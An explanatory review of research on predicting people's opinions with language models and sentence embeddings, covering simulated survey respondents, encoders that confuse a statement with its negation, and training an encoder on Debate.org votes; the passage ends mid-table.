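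Ma and Powell put chance accuracy at 29.4%. Picking among five answers at random would be right 20% of the time, so their figure seems to account for some answers being more popular. Always guessing the most common answer might well score higher than 29.4%, but they do not report that baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4o's 40% to 45% accuracy came from the person's other answers. The correlations in their second study are stronger evidence that GPT-4o's predictions reflect which attitudes go together.

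They also looked separately at the statements for which the random forest did better with dissimilar predictors than with similar ones. There were 24 such statements with three predictors and 14 with eight.

| Predictors, on those statements only | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 41.2% | 43.9% |
| 3 dissimilar | 42.0% | 47.3% |
| 8 similar | 40.8% | 45.1% |
| 8 dissimilar | 42.2% | 47.6% |

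GPT-4o also did better with the dissimilar predictors on these statements, by 0.8 and 1.4 points. Ma and Powell call this a clear demonstration that GPT-4o does not need similar wording, though the differences are small and rest on few statements. GPT-4o came closer to the random forest when it had similar predictors, which they take as a sign that it does use surface similarity. But they selected these statements because the random forest did well on them with dissimilar predictors, and some of that success will have been luck. Across all 64 statements, GPT-4o was about as close to the random forest with either kind of predictor.

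Ma and Powell chose the dissimilar predictors using correlations among the same people whose answers they wanted to predict, which gave GPT-4o help it would not normally have. Someone with only one person's record could not choose predictors this way. They would need a survey in which many other people had answered both the old questions and the new one, and they could use that survey to train the random forest, which was about four points more accurate.

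### Does it help to know why someone holds a view?

Two people can oppose the same policy for different reasons, and those reasons might predict their other opinions better than the opposition itself does. To test this, Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PRIMEX*, asked 858 US residents 30 questions, ten from each of three Pew surveys on food and biomedical issues, economic inequality, and what America will be like in 2050. Respondents wrote explanations for nine of their answers. One person who opposed animal testing wrote that animals plainly feel a range of emotions, and that having the power to hurt them does not justify doing so.

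They also completed an 18-item questionnaire on "primal world beliefs", general beliefs about the world such as whether it is safe or dangerous. These beliefs were somewhat related to opinions. For example, people who saw the world as good were more likely to think that children will have a better standard of living in future, with a correlation of 0.34.

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues ran two tests on 428 of the respondents. In the first, they gave the model the nine explained answers, three from each survey, and had it predict the other 21. In the second, they gave it all ten answers on food and biomedical issues, three of them with explanations, and had it predict the 20 answers about inequality and 2050. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a much smaller open-weight model.

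| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o, same topics | Mistral, same topics | GPT-4o, new topics | Mistral, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 42.4 | 42.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Demographics and earlier answers | 45.2 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| The same, plus worldview | 46.2 | 41.9 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| The same, plus explanations | 48.1 | 46.2 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus worldview and explanations | 48.3 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 40.8 |

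When the known answers came from the same surveys as the new questions, explanations added three points for GPT-4o, about as much as the answers themselves had added to demographics. On new topics, explanations added 0.4 points. The second test put them at a slight disadvantage, because the model had only three explanations, compared with nine in the first. Still, if people's reasons revealed principles that govern their views across subjects, even three should probably have helped more.

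A further test shows that part of the benefit did not come from the respondents' own reasoning. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write plausible explanations from a person's demographics and a single answer. These explanations contain no new facts about the person, but adding them raised accuracy on the same topics from 45.2% to 46.3%. Genuine explanations raised it by nearly two points more than the invented ones. The most useful of these genuine explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful and closer in wording to the questions the model had to answer, so some may have partly answered those questions.

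### Evidence about one subject, questions about another

The new-topics test also provides evidence on how well stances on one subject predict stances on another, a question Malone and colleagues left open. Ten answers about food and medicine raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about inequality and the future by only 0.6 points over demographics, which included political affiliation.

Ma and Powell report results that seem much more encouraging, but they chose the dissimilar statements that best predicted each target. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues used answers to a different survey, which is closer to having a record of a person that covers the wrong subject. Their study has no equivalent of the random forest, so it can't show whether those ten answers contained little information about the new topics or the models failed to use the information they did contain.

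A longer record may not solve the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model people's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly from personality tests. They then tested how well it could imitate those people in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

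| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Peng and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between using the full record and using only the 14 demographic details in it. The full record more clearly improved the correlation, which measures whether the model gives higher answers for people who really gave higher ones, but at 0.20 it was still weak. The new studies covered behaviour and preferences as well as opinions, and most of the 500 questions had little to do with what those studies asked, so a record of stances on related issues should do better.

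### Simulated respondents who are too consistent

Several studies from 2026 found that models also exaggerate correlations between attitudes when they answer whole surveys as simulated people, so the tendency isn't limited to GPT-4o or to tests that present one statement at a time. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitude questions. They gave each simulated person demographic traits and measured constraint, the degree to which a person's attitudes predict one another. One of their measures was the share of variation in all the answers that a single underlying dimension could explain. Constraint was substantially higher among the simulated people than among the real respondents. Controlling for demographic traits also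 reduced it much more among the simulated people, so the models were relying on those traits to link opinions far more than people's real answers justify.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured how much models exaggerate the links between opinions and the influence of party. Using three models and three US surveys, they described each respondent by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They then drew an answer to each question from the model's probabilities, or used the answer it generated where the probabilities were unavailable. This avoids using a single best guess for everyone who gives the same answer. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were still 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6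 times as much of the variation in answers as it should have.

Newer and more capable models seem to have this problem too. The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent commercial model from OpenAI. Its simulated respondents' opinions varied less than half as much within each party as those of real party supporters. However, it answered all of a person's questions in one go, whereas the two open models that Bang and colleagues tested answered them separately. Seeing its earlier answers may have made its later ones more consistent, so this comparison does not show that better models exaggerate more.

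Human carelessness could explain some of the difference, since hasty or random answers weaken the correlations between people's opinions, but it can't explain all of it. Answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the open models, were only about half as repeatable as those of people who retook the survey ten days later, even after Bang and colleagues adjusted the model's totals to match each party's real ones. That much randomness should have made the model's correlations weaker than the human ones, yet its correlations between unrelated issues were 1.2 times as strong.

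Converse's findings suggest that models may have learned these tight connections from politically engaged writers, but none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

Simulated people differ from real ones in more than their excessive consistency. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. They scaled the result so that a second sample of real people would score about 1. Higher scores mean that some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

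| Source of the simulated answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with the totals for each question corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than drawing each answer independently, which ignores every link between opinions, largely because they got the overall popularity of answers wrong. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the totals, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so what they had learned about links between opinions was of some use. The statistical model did much better, but it had learned from the same respondents used in the evaluation.

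Three of the six models produced simulated people whose answers clustered around typical sets, as one would expect from excessive consistency. On the election survey, the other three tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Giving the models all of a simulated person's previous answers, instead of at most three, improved the scores of all six on both surveys, but none scored as well as the statistical model.

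These simulations mostly started from demographics, so they do not directly measure how much a model exaggerates when it has a real person's stances. The evidence on that is mixed. Earlier stances can show that someone departs from their party's usual positions, but in the tests by Wang and colleagues described in the previous section, a demographic label still overrode eight of a person's real answers in the models' predictions. People with unusual combinations of views, such as a conservative who wants stricter gun laws, are most at risk of wrong predictions, though a record of stances should be most useful for predicting their opinions.

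Making a model's answers more random does not help these people. Bang and colleagues found that raising the randomness setting, telling the model to avoid stereotypes or adding a life story weakened the excessive correlations, but mostly by making answers less stable. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days, compared with 15% to 18% for Qwen's simulated respondents under these remedies.

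Their own solution gives each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, and gives more of them to people described as less interested in politics. When they compared methods at close to human levels of stability, this one reproduced human correlations best for both open models on all three surveys. It makes a simulated population more realistic, but because it draws the departures at random, predicting which conservative favours stricter gun laws still requires information about that particular person.

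## Where untuned embeddings place opposing statements

Most of the studies so far asked a text-generating model for an answer. The alternative is to use embeddings and predict whichever answer lies closer to the person's earlier statements. This works only if distance reflects which views people hold together. In an untuned encoder, an embedding model not yet trained on people's opinions, distance mostly does not reflect this, and a statement often lies right beside its opposite.

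Before their own training, Lee and colleagues tested where untuned embeddings place opposing statements. They built triplets from Debate.org votes, each with an anchor statement, a view that the anchor's supporters also held, and a contrast. The contrast was either the direct opposite of the anchor or a view held by people on the opposite side. For example, a triplet might pair the anchor "abortion is morally justified" with the shared view "same-sex marriage should be legal" and the contrast "abortion is not morally justified". The encoder gets a triplet right if the anchor lies nearer to the shared view than to the contrast.

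Sentence-BERT, an encoder designed to compare whole sentences, was right on 37.6% of the test triplets. BERT, an older language model not designed for that, was right on 35.6%. Both scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Scores this far below half point to a systematic error. Reversing all of Sentence-BERT's answers would make 62.4% of them right, but this would not show that the encoder contained hidden information about beliefs. The direct opposite of an anchor differs from it by one word, while the shared view is usually about another subject and may have little in common with the anchor except the template. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the contrasts were direct opposites, and that the encoder failed on all of those and did no better than chance on the rest. It would then score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, almost exactly the measured 0.376. The encoder could therefore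 score this low simply by carrying no information about how different subjects relate.

On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning, Sentence-BERT's similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.877 with the human ratings, compared with 0.615 for BERT. On the belief triplets, however, Sentence-BERT scored only two points higher than BERT.

### How the map can split by template

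Lee and colleagues also mapped all the belief statements using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Before training, the statements formed two separate clusters, one for those beginning "I agree" and one for those beginning "I disagree", regardless of topic. Statements about God were split between the two clusters, as were statements about abortion.

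The triplet scores show that the encoder clearly separates agreement from disagreement, yet it places a statement close to its own opposite. These findings seem to conflict, but a toy model shows how they can both be true. The model is only an illustration, and Lee and colleagues did not propose it. It gives each statement one coordinate for each topic and one for the template.

| Statement | Topic X | Topic Y | Template |
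|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with X | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagree with X | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Agree with Y | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two opposing statements differ only in the last column, so they lie 2 apart. The two agreements differ in both topic columns:

$$d=\sqrt{3^2+3^2+0^2}=4.24$$

If people who agree with X usually also agree with Y, the untuned embedding orders this triplet incorrectly, because the opposing statement is less than half as far from the anchor as Y is.

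With only these two topics, a map would split by topic. The result changes as topics are added, because each new topic needs an axis of its own, while all statements share the template axis. Suppose there are *n* equally common topics, with as many agreements as disagreements on each. The variance along the template axis is always 1, but along any direction that separates topics it is

$$\frac{9}{n}$$

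With more than nine topics, the template becomes the direction of greatest variation. With 100 topics, it accounts for about 10% of all the variation, and every other direction accounts for less than 1%. A map of only the leading directions then splits cleanly into "agree" and "disagree". In the full space, every statement is still closer to its opposite (a distance of 2) than to a statement with the same stance on another topic (4.24).

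The real embeddings represent tens of thousands of debate titles in 768 dimensions, and their variation was spread across many directions. In the untuned Sentence-BERT, the ten leading directions captured only 40.1% of it, so a two-dimensional map left out most of the variation that determines the distances between statements.

### What this does to predictions

Lee and colleagues represented each user by the average of their belief vectors, and predicted the side of a new debate that lay closer to that average. In the toy model, let *m* be the user's average on the template axis. Three PRO votes and one CON vote give *m* = (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The PRO and CON versions of a new statement have the same topic coordinates, so these cancel when one compares the squared distances:

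$$d_{CON}^2-d_{PRO}^2=(m+1)^2-(m-1)^2=4m$$

If *m* is positive, PRO is closer. The model therefore predicts PRO on every debate for anyone who has mostly voted PRO, even on topics they have voted on before. If someone had agreed that abortion is morally justified and that same-sex marriage and drugs should be legal, the model would predict that they also agree that abortion should be banned.

The real untuned encoder did somewhat better than this suggests. A predictor that uses no information about the person can reach an accuracy of 0.532 and a macro F1 of about 0.5 on these votes. Sentence-BERT scored just above both, with an accuracy of 0.565 and a macro F1 of 0.527. BERT exceeded only the accuracy baseline, with an accuracy of 0.541 and a macro F1 of 0.496.

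On votes that are 53.2% PRO, Sentence-BERT's accuracy and macro F1 together imply that roughly three quarters or more of its predictions were the same answer. The toy model would produce this imbalance if most of the test votes came from users whose records leaned the same way, though other causes are possible.

A habit of voting PRO may also help predict a person's next vote. Debaters counted as voters for their own side, so someone who liked to put forward and defend propositions could build up a long PRO record and keep adding to it. An encoder could beat the majority baseline by following such habits, without any information about the person's beliefs. Neither of the study's simple baselines follows each user's own habit, so the comparison can't show how much of the small gain came from it.

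Lee and colleagues then placed the users on the map, coloured by the party and religion they had reported. With the untuned encoder, Democrats and Republicans did not form clearly separate groups, and neither did Christians and atheists. A possible reason, based on the toy model, is that members of the two parties vote PRO on different propositions but may do so about equally often, which would give them the same average on the template axis. However, the map shows only two of 768 directions, and the parties might still differ along one that it leaves out.

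### One view, two templates

Even if the encoder weighted the template correctly, "agree" and "disagree" would be a poor guide to what people believe, because Debate.org users worded their own titles and could put the same question in a positive or a negative form.

| Statement | View | Position in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| I agree: There is a god | Believer | (3, 0, 1) |
| I disagree: There is a god | Atheist | (3, 0, −1) |
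| I agree: There is no god | Atheist | (3, 0, 1) |
| I disagree: There is no god | Believer | (3, 0, −1) |

The toy model puts each atheist statement at exactly the same point as a believer's. A real encoder would separate them a little, because the word "no" has some effect. But adding the separate effects of "disagree" and "no" can't give the right arrangement, because either word alone makes the statement an atheist's, while the two together make it a believer's again. The encoder has to represent the combination of the two words.

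Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose an atheist voted CON on "There is a god" and PRO on "There is no god". The embeddings of the two statements average to (3, 0, 0). A believer who cast the opposite votes has the same average, so a predictor that uses averages cannot tell the two people apart.

### Why similarity training brings opposites together

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, attribute the problem to the tasks encoders are trained on. The main ones are finding texts that answer a query and judging whether two texts have similar meanings, and training on either tends to place texts about the same subject close together. This suits a search engine, because someone who wants to know whether coffee is bad for the heart should get pages that argue either side.

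Human ratings of similarity also depend first on topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the rating scale of a common benchmark, converted to run from 0 to 1. Two sentences score 0 if they are on different topics, 0.2 if they are on the same topic but not equivalent, 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, and 1 if they are completely equivalent. The scale has no separate score for sentences that contradict each other.

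This is the benchmark on which Sentence-BERT did so well. Judging by its full name, roberta-base-nli-stsb-mean-tokens, the version that Lee and colleagues used was also trained on the benchmark's ratings ("stsb"). Its training on natural language inference ("nli"), a task in which some of the sentence pairs are contradictions, evidently did not keep opposing statements apart.

Words with opposite meanings cause a similar problem. "Love" and "hate" fit into the same sentences, so a model that learns from the contexts in which words appear tends to represent them similarly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes text encoders as insensitive to both negation and antonyms, and extends the problem to hedging, words that show how sure a speaker is. An encoder that handles hedging badly may place "global warming is real" close to "global warming might be real". For belief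 prediction, this is a smaller error than confusing opposites, but it would matter for surveys that ask how strongly people agree.

### Tests of newer encoders

Sentence-BERT and BERT are old models, so Cao tested several later encoders that had done well on general benchmarks. In one example, Cao compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and with a simple negation. Eight of the nine encoders in the example gave the negation a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

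Cao then used software to negate sentences throughout the benchmark and checked whether each original lay closer to its negation or to the sentence people had compared it with. The table gives averages across the encoders.

| Human similarity rating of the other sentence | Negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 51.6% |
| 0.8–1 | 22.8% |

The first row resembles the belief triplets, in which the view that should be closer is often about another subject. In that row, the encoders nearly always placed the negation closer. The last row shows that they did respond to negation, since they usually placed a true paraphrase closer than a negated sentence. On average, they placed a negated sentence about as close as one that differed in some important detail, which is defensible on the benchmark's scale but unsuitable for predicting opinions.

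Blair and colleagues used a harder test in which the paraphrase avoided the original's wording. One person had said that something should be legal, then written "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free". The opposing version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The matching version restated the original point as "freedom requires legislation without religious influence". Sentence-T5-XL, a larger relative of the encoders above, gave the opposing version a cosine similarity to the original of 0.87 and the matching version 0.82.

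They split the difference between two such similarities into two parts. With *a* for the person's own text, *p* for the statement that person prefers and *n* for the other statement,

$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n)=\Delta_S+\Delta_T$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the embedding directions that carry stance and values, and the second comes from all the other directions, which carry things like wording and style. In the example, the total is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05, so on this account the second part outweighed the first.

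GPT-4o produced 875 triplets of this kind by rewriting statements from participants in online discussions and surveys. Blair and colleagues also tested each encoder on natural triplets, each combining a participant's own text with two existing statements, one of which the participant had rated more favourably than the other.

| Encoder | Natural triplets | Rewritten triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
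| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Because the rewriting forced wording and opinion to conflict in every case, the lowest scores show how completely wording can override opinion, but not how often the two conflict in ordinary writing. In the natural data, similarity helped somewhat in predicting approval. When Blair and colleagues sorted the statements each participant had voted on by similarity to that participant's own text, approval was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar.

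Blair and colleagues conclude that this signal comes almost entirely from features of the text that merely accompany opinion. People who share a position often share its vocabulary. The rewritten triplets support that explanation but don't quite establish it, because an encoder that is somewhat sensitive to opinion but more sensitive to wording would also fail on them. Its sensitivity to opinion could still contribute to the signal on natural text.

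When people write freely, supporters and opponents of a policy may choose different words, which could help embeddings tell them apart. The Debate.org test mostly removes this difference, because Lee and colleagues compared two versions of the same title that used the same words except "agree" and "disagree". Any resemblance between the title's wording and a user's earlier statements therefore applied almost equally to both versions.

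### Encoders trained to recognise stance

Introne (2023), in *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, found the same failure while trying to map beliefs about climate change. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine similarity of 0.9. Introne tried 14 models on a small set of such sentences, including some models adapted to political tweets or climate topics, and all did poorly.

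To get training labels, Introne sorted 25,981 active Twitter users by which accounts they retweeted. About 83% fell into a group that accepted climate change and 17% into a group of sceptics. Introne then fine-tuned an encoder on pairs of the users' sentences. Pairs from the same group kept the similarity the untuned encoder had given them. For pairs from opposite groups, the version that worked best turned positive similarities into negative ones.

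Before this training, no cluster of sentences had a sceptical majority. Afterwards some did, under every variant of the training that Introne tried. The earlier result is partly explained by sceptics having written far fewer of the sentences. If an encoder grouped sentences purely by subject, accepters would outnumber sceptics in most clusters. The later result shows that an encoder can learn to separate two camps when its training includes the information that they disagree, but it doesn't show which beliefs divide them.

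Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, took a more general approach by fine-tuning sentence encoders on arguments for and against controversial claims. They report that this made the encoders more useful for detecting stances and studying opinion. Hugging Face employee tomaarsen's post *Compatibility with Sentence Transformers* includes sample code that loads their model as an adapter (a set of added weights) on top of all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that gave Introne's two climate sentences a similarity of 0.9.

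However, this stance-aware model did not work well when Blair and colleagues tried it on their own task. One probable reason is that predicting a vote on gun control from a vote on abortion takes more than recognising opposition within a topic. The encoder also needs to represent which positions on the two issues tend to go together, and arguments for and against single claims may not contain that information.

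An encoder can get much better at separating opposing statements and remain just as bad at predicting what a person thinks. In the toy model, suppose training stretches the template axis so that "agree" is 10 and "disagree" is −10. Opposing statements are now 20 apart, while agreements on two topics are still only 4.24 apart. The encoder now gets every triplet right when the contrast is a direct opposite and the shared view is also an agreement. But its prediction for a new debate is still PRO for anyone who has mostly voted PRO.

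### Information that the distances hide

An encoder may still capture stance even when the distances between its embeddings fail to separate opposing statements. A distance gives all 768 dimensions equal weight, so a few that carry stance can have little effect compared with the many that carry the subject. Cao tested this by reweighting the dimensions without changing the encoder.

The method uses triplets made up of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so for every dimension *k* one can take its contribution to the similarity with the paraphrase and subtract its contribution to the similarity with the negation. Averaging the difference over many triplets and rescaling it gives a score *v* for each dimension, which then determines the weight:

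$$w_k=\frac{e^{a v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a v_i}}$$

Dimensions that help to tell paraphrases from negations get more weight, by an amount that the constant *a* controls. Cao reports significant improvements on simple and complex tests of negation, including for encoders built from large language models. These improvements show that the encoders already captured negation, but weighting all dimensions equally obscured it. The original weights remain available for tasks such as search, where the topic is more important.

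Blair and colleagues found something similar for opinions. They used participants' votes on a topic to learn a linear projection, which keeps a small number of weighted combinations of the original dimensions and discards the rest. In the example about religion and politics, the similarity of the opposing statement fell from 0.87 to −0.74 and that of the matching statement rose from 0.82 to 0.99. The encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained enough information to distinguish the two positions. But finding the right combinations required votes, which may not be available for a new topic.

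Text-generating models can also contain more information about opinions than appears in their answers. These models pass a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. A last step, called the unembedding, turns the final list into probabilities for the next word. Researchers can bypass that step by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the layers' numbers as input.

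Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, used this approach to predict how 22 demographic groups answer questions on many topics. Predictions from the models' internal numbers matched the distribution of human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. This improvement was competitive with that from fine-tuning and required nearly one three-hundredth of the computation.

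They found that the information emerged rapidly in the middle layers, and traced the gap between this information and the outputs to the unembedding. They also identified internal features that responded selectively to particular demographic groups. Changing these features moved a model's answers towards or away from a group's answers, which shows better than a correlation would that the model uses the features when it answers.

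There are two reasons not to apply this finding directly to belief prediction. First, the probe learned from human answers, so some of its success may come from patterns in those answers rather than from what the model already contained. Second, it predicted the spread of answers within a group, not any one member's answer.

A prompted model may fail for different reasons than an untuned encoder. An encoder's prediction depends on distances between fixed points, whereas a prompted model processes the person's stances and the new proposition together, so it can in principle work out that disagreeing with "There is a god" means the same as agreeing with "There is no god". In Ma and Powell's experiments, described in the previous section, GPT-4o recovered many links between attitudes whose wording had little in common, so it was not relying on textual similarity alone. A prompted model could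 make errors because it misjudges how strongly opinions are linked, has trouble with a long list of votes, or loses information when it produces its answer. Researchers could test the last possibility for individuals by giving a model one person's stances and comparing a probe's prediction of that person's next vote with the model's written answer.

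## Training an embedding on which views people hold together

To make distances between statements useful for predicting opinions, Lee and colleagues trained Sentence-BERT further on the Debate.org votes. The training objective favored placing a statement near others that the same people held. All the new information about which views go together came from the votes, since nobody labelled the statements as liberal, religious or anything else.

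### From votes to triplets

For each belief statement, Lee and colleagues took everyone who agreed with it and listed all the other statements each person agreed with. So if twelve people agreed both that abortion is morally justified and that same-sex marriage should be legal, the marriage statement appears twelve times in the abortion statement's list.

Each statement served in turn as the anchor. Lee and colleagues randomly drew up to five positive examples from its list, so views that often accompanied the anchor were more likely to be chosen. They also drew up to five negative examples, each either the anchor's direct opposite or a statement from the opposite's list. Pairing every positive with every negative gives at most 25 triplets per anchor. They repeated the training five times with different splits of the debates, using about 80% for training and the rest for testing. The training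 sets contained an average of 1,354,123 triplets.

These triplets rest on much less evidence than their number suggests. There are only about 3.2 votes per title, or 1.6 per belief statement. Many anchors therefore have only one or two supporters, and their positive examples are whatever else those people voted for. Lee and colleagues also built a network from the training votes, and it has the same problem. They linked two statements whenever a user held both, which gave 5.8 million links. Only about 2% remained after they removed links that rested on a single user and kept the largest connected group of statements.

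An encoder can partly make up for this by combining evidence from different titles. "God exists" and "There is a god" are separate entries in a table of votes, but an encoder already places them close together, so training on one also moves the other's embedding.

### The training loss

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the encoder is from the desired arrangement. For an anchor *a*, a positive example *p* and a negative example *n*, it is

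$$L=\max\big(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+5,\;0\big)$$

where *d* is Euclidean distance. The loss reaches zero only when the negative example is at least 5 farther from the anchor than the positive one.

In the toy model from the previous section, the anchor "agree with X" is 4.24 away from the positive example "agree with Y" and 2 away from the negative example "disagree with X". The loss is 4.24 − 2 + 5 = 7.24. Suppose training changes these distances to 3 and 7. The positive example is now closer than the negative one, but the loss is still 3 − 7 + 5 = 1, so training continues to push the examples apart. At distances of 2 and 8, the sum is −1, so the loss is 0 and the triplet has no further effect.

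Because people combine views differently, a statement can be a positive example for an anchor in some triplets and a negative example in others. Lee and colleagues kept these conflicting triplets so that the encoder would learn degrees of similarity. The loss does not guarantee this, however. Suppose that B is the positive example and C the negative one in a share *q* of the triplets, with their roles reversed in the rest. If B is closer to the anchor by a margin *m* between 0 and 5, the average loss is

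$$q(5-m)+(1-q)(5+m)=5-(2q-1)m$$

Whenever *q* is above one half, this loss is lowest at *m* = 5, so a view that wins 60% of the triplets has the same ideal margin as one that wins 80%. In practice, the margins probably still differ somewhat, because the encoder can't move each statement independently and the larger majority has a stronger effect on training. But the loss favours treating a weak tendency as a strong one, much as GPT-4o did with weak correlations between survey answers.

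Blair and colleagues trained their encoders with a different loss, called Bradley–Terry, which does preserve the proportions:

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

Here *m* is the difference between two cosine similarities. With conflicting triplets, the ideal margin is the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 0.41 for a 60% majority and 1.39 for an 80% majority.

### What the training changed

After training, the encoder ordered 94.6% of the training triplets correctly, and 67.4% of triplets from debates outside the training data. It scored below 40% on both before training. The gap between the two scores after training suggests that the encoder memorised many pairings that do not hold in general, which is expected because a pairing often reflects a single person's record. The test triplets contain the same kind of noise, so no encoder could order all of them correctly, and it is unclear how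 close 67.4% is to the best possible score.

Some of the improvement may also come from learning a fairly simple rule, that the "agree" and "disagree" versions of a title belong far apart. Suppose again that a quarter of the negative examples were direct opposites, and that the trained encoder got all of those right. Its accuracy on the remaining triplets would then be only

$$\frac{0.674-0.25}{0.75}=0.565$$

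Lee and colleagues give only a combined score of 67.4%, so the encoder's score on links between different debates could be higher or lower. Prediction depends on these links, and the encoder may have learned them much less well than a score of 67.4% would indicate.

Training lowered the encoder's score on the general similarity benchmark from 0.877 to 0.718. Some loss was to be expected, because belief training separates opposing statements on the same topic and brings together views on different topics. Lee and colleagues still considered general language understanding important, because the encoder must place propositions it was not trained on. However, BERT still ordered 66.9% of the test triplets correctly after belief training lowered its benchmark score to 0.476. Good performance on the benchmark therefore seems to matter little for this task.

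The map was no longer organized mainly by template. Statements about God still formed two clusters, but each now contained both "I agree" and "I disagree" statements, grouped by the view they expressed. This suggests that the encoder had learned to combine "disagree" with the wording of the title, so that disagreeing with "There is a god" lies near agreeing with "There is no god". When Lee and colleagues replaced the template "I agree with the following" with new phrases such as "I support the following statement", without further training, accuracy on the test triplets stayed between 67.2% and 67.4%. They left the titles unchanged, so this does not show how well the encoder would handle reworded titles.

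### The layout of the belief space

After training, the ten leading directions captured 68.9% of the variation between statements, up from 40.1%, as many positions that had been separate now fell along a few shared directions.

The first of these directions mostly separates belief in God and opposition to abortion from disbelief and support for abortion rights. Statements about gay marriage, evolution and drugs also form two dense clusters on a map of the first two directions. Opinions about PlayStation split along the second direction, and those about Harry Potter and Twilight split on a map of the third and fourth. Statements about education or society are spread out, probably because each word covers many separate questions.

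Lee and colleagues chose their twelve example topics partly for their distinct patterns, so the examples don't show how common such clusters are. All the statements together form a single smooth hump, with no division into two camps.

Lee and colleagues again placed each user at the average of their statements' vectors:

$$\vec u=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\vec b_i$$

Democrats and Republicans separated along the first direction of the resulting map, and so did Christians and atheists. The labels came from users' profiles and were not used in training, so the separation came from the votes alone. However, most of the votes that determined each user's position were probably in the training data, which the encoder fits far better than new debates. The map may therefore separate these groups more cleanly than new users' votes would.

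Lee and colleagues also used the profiles to measure the distance between the average supporter and the average opponent of each of the 48 "big issues". This distance had a correlation of 0.627 with the gap between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who supported the issue, so the party gap accounts for about 39% of the variation in distance. Supporters and opponents of gay marriage were the farthest apart, while users who disagreed about free trade, term limits or a smoking ban were relatively close.

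Lee and colleagues tested whether a language model was needed by looking for communities in a network built directly from votes. Standard community-finding methods scattered statements about God and abortion across many groups, and a similar network of users did not separate the parties. This comparison favours the encoder, because the network treats differently worded versions of the same proposition as unrelated. Still, the encoder has the practical advantage that it can place a proposition nobody has voted on, which the network cannot do.

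### Predicting a new vote

Lee and colleagues predicted votes the same way they had with the untuned encoder. They averaged the user's statements from the training debates, then chose whichever version of a new debate's title lay closer to that average. Each of the five test sets covered between 10,379 and 10,644 users, with an average history of nearly 11 votes.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
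|---|---|---|
| Trained Sentence-BERT | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Trained BERT | 0.579 | 0.578 |
| Untuned Sentence-BERT | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Majority baseline | 0.532 | 0.347 |
| Random choice | 0.499 | 0.499 |

The trained encoder predicted about 59% of votes correctly, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common side. Its macro F1 was 24.3 points above that baseline and 9.1 points above random choice, which is the fairer comparison for macro F1. Compared with the untuned encoder, belief training raised accuracy by 2.5 points and macro F1 by 6.3 points.

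The debates in this test were new to the encoder, but its training data included other votes by the same users. It could therefore have learned to place a particular person's views near each other, so Lee and colleagues trained and tested it again under five other conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.590 | 0.590 |
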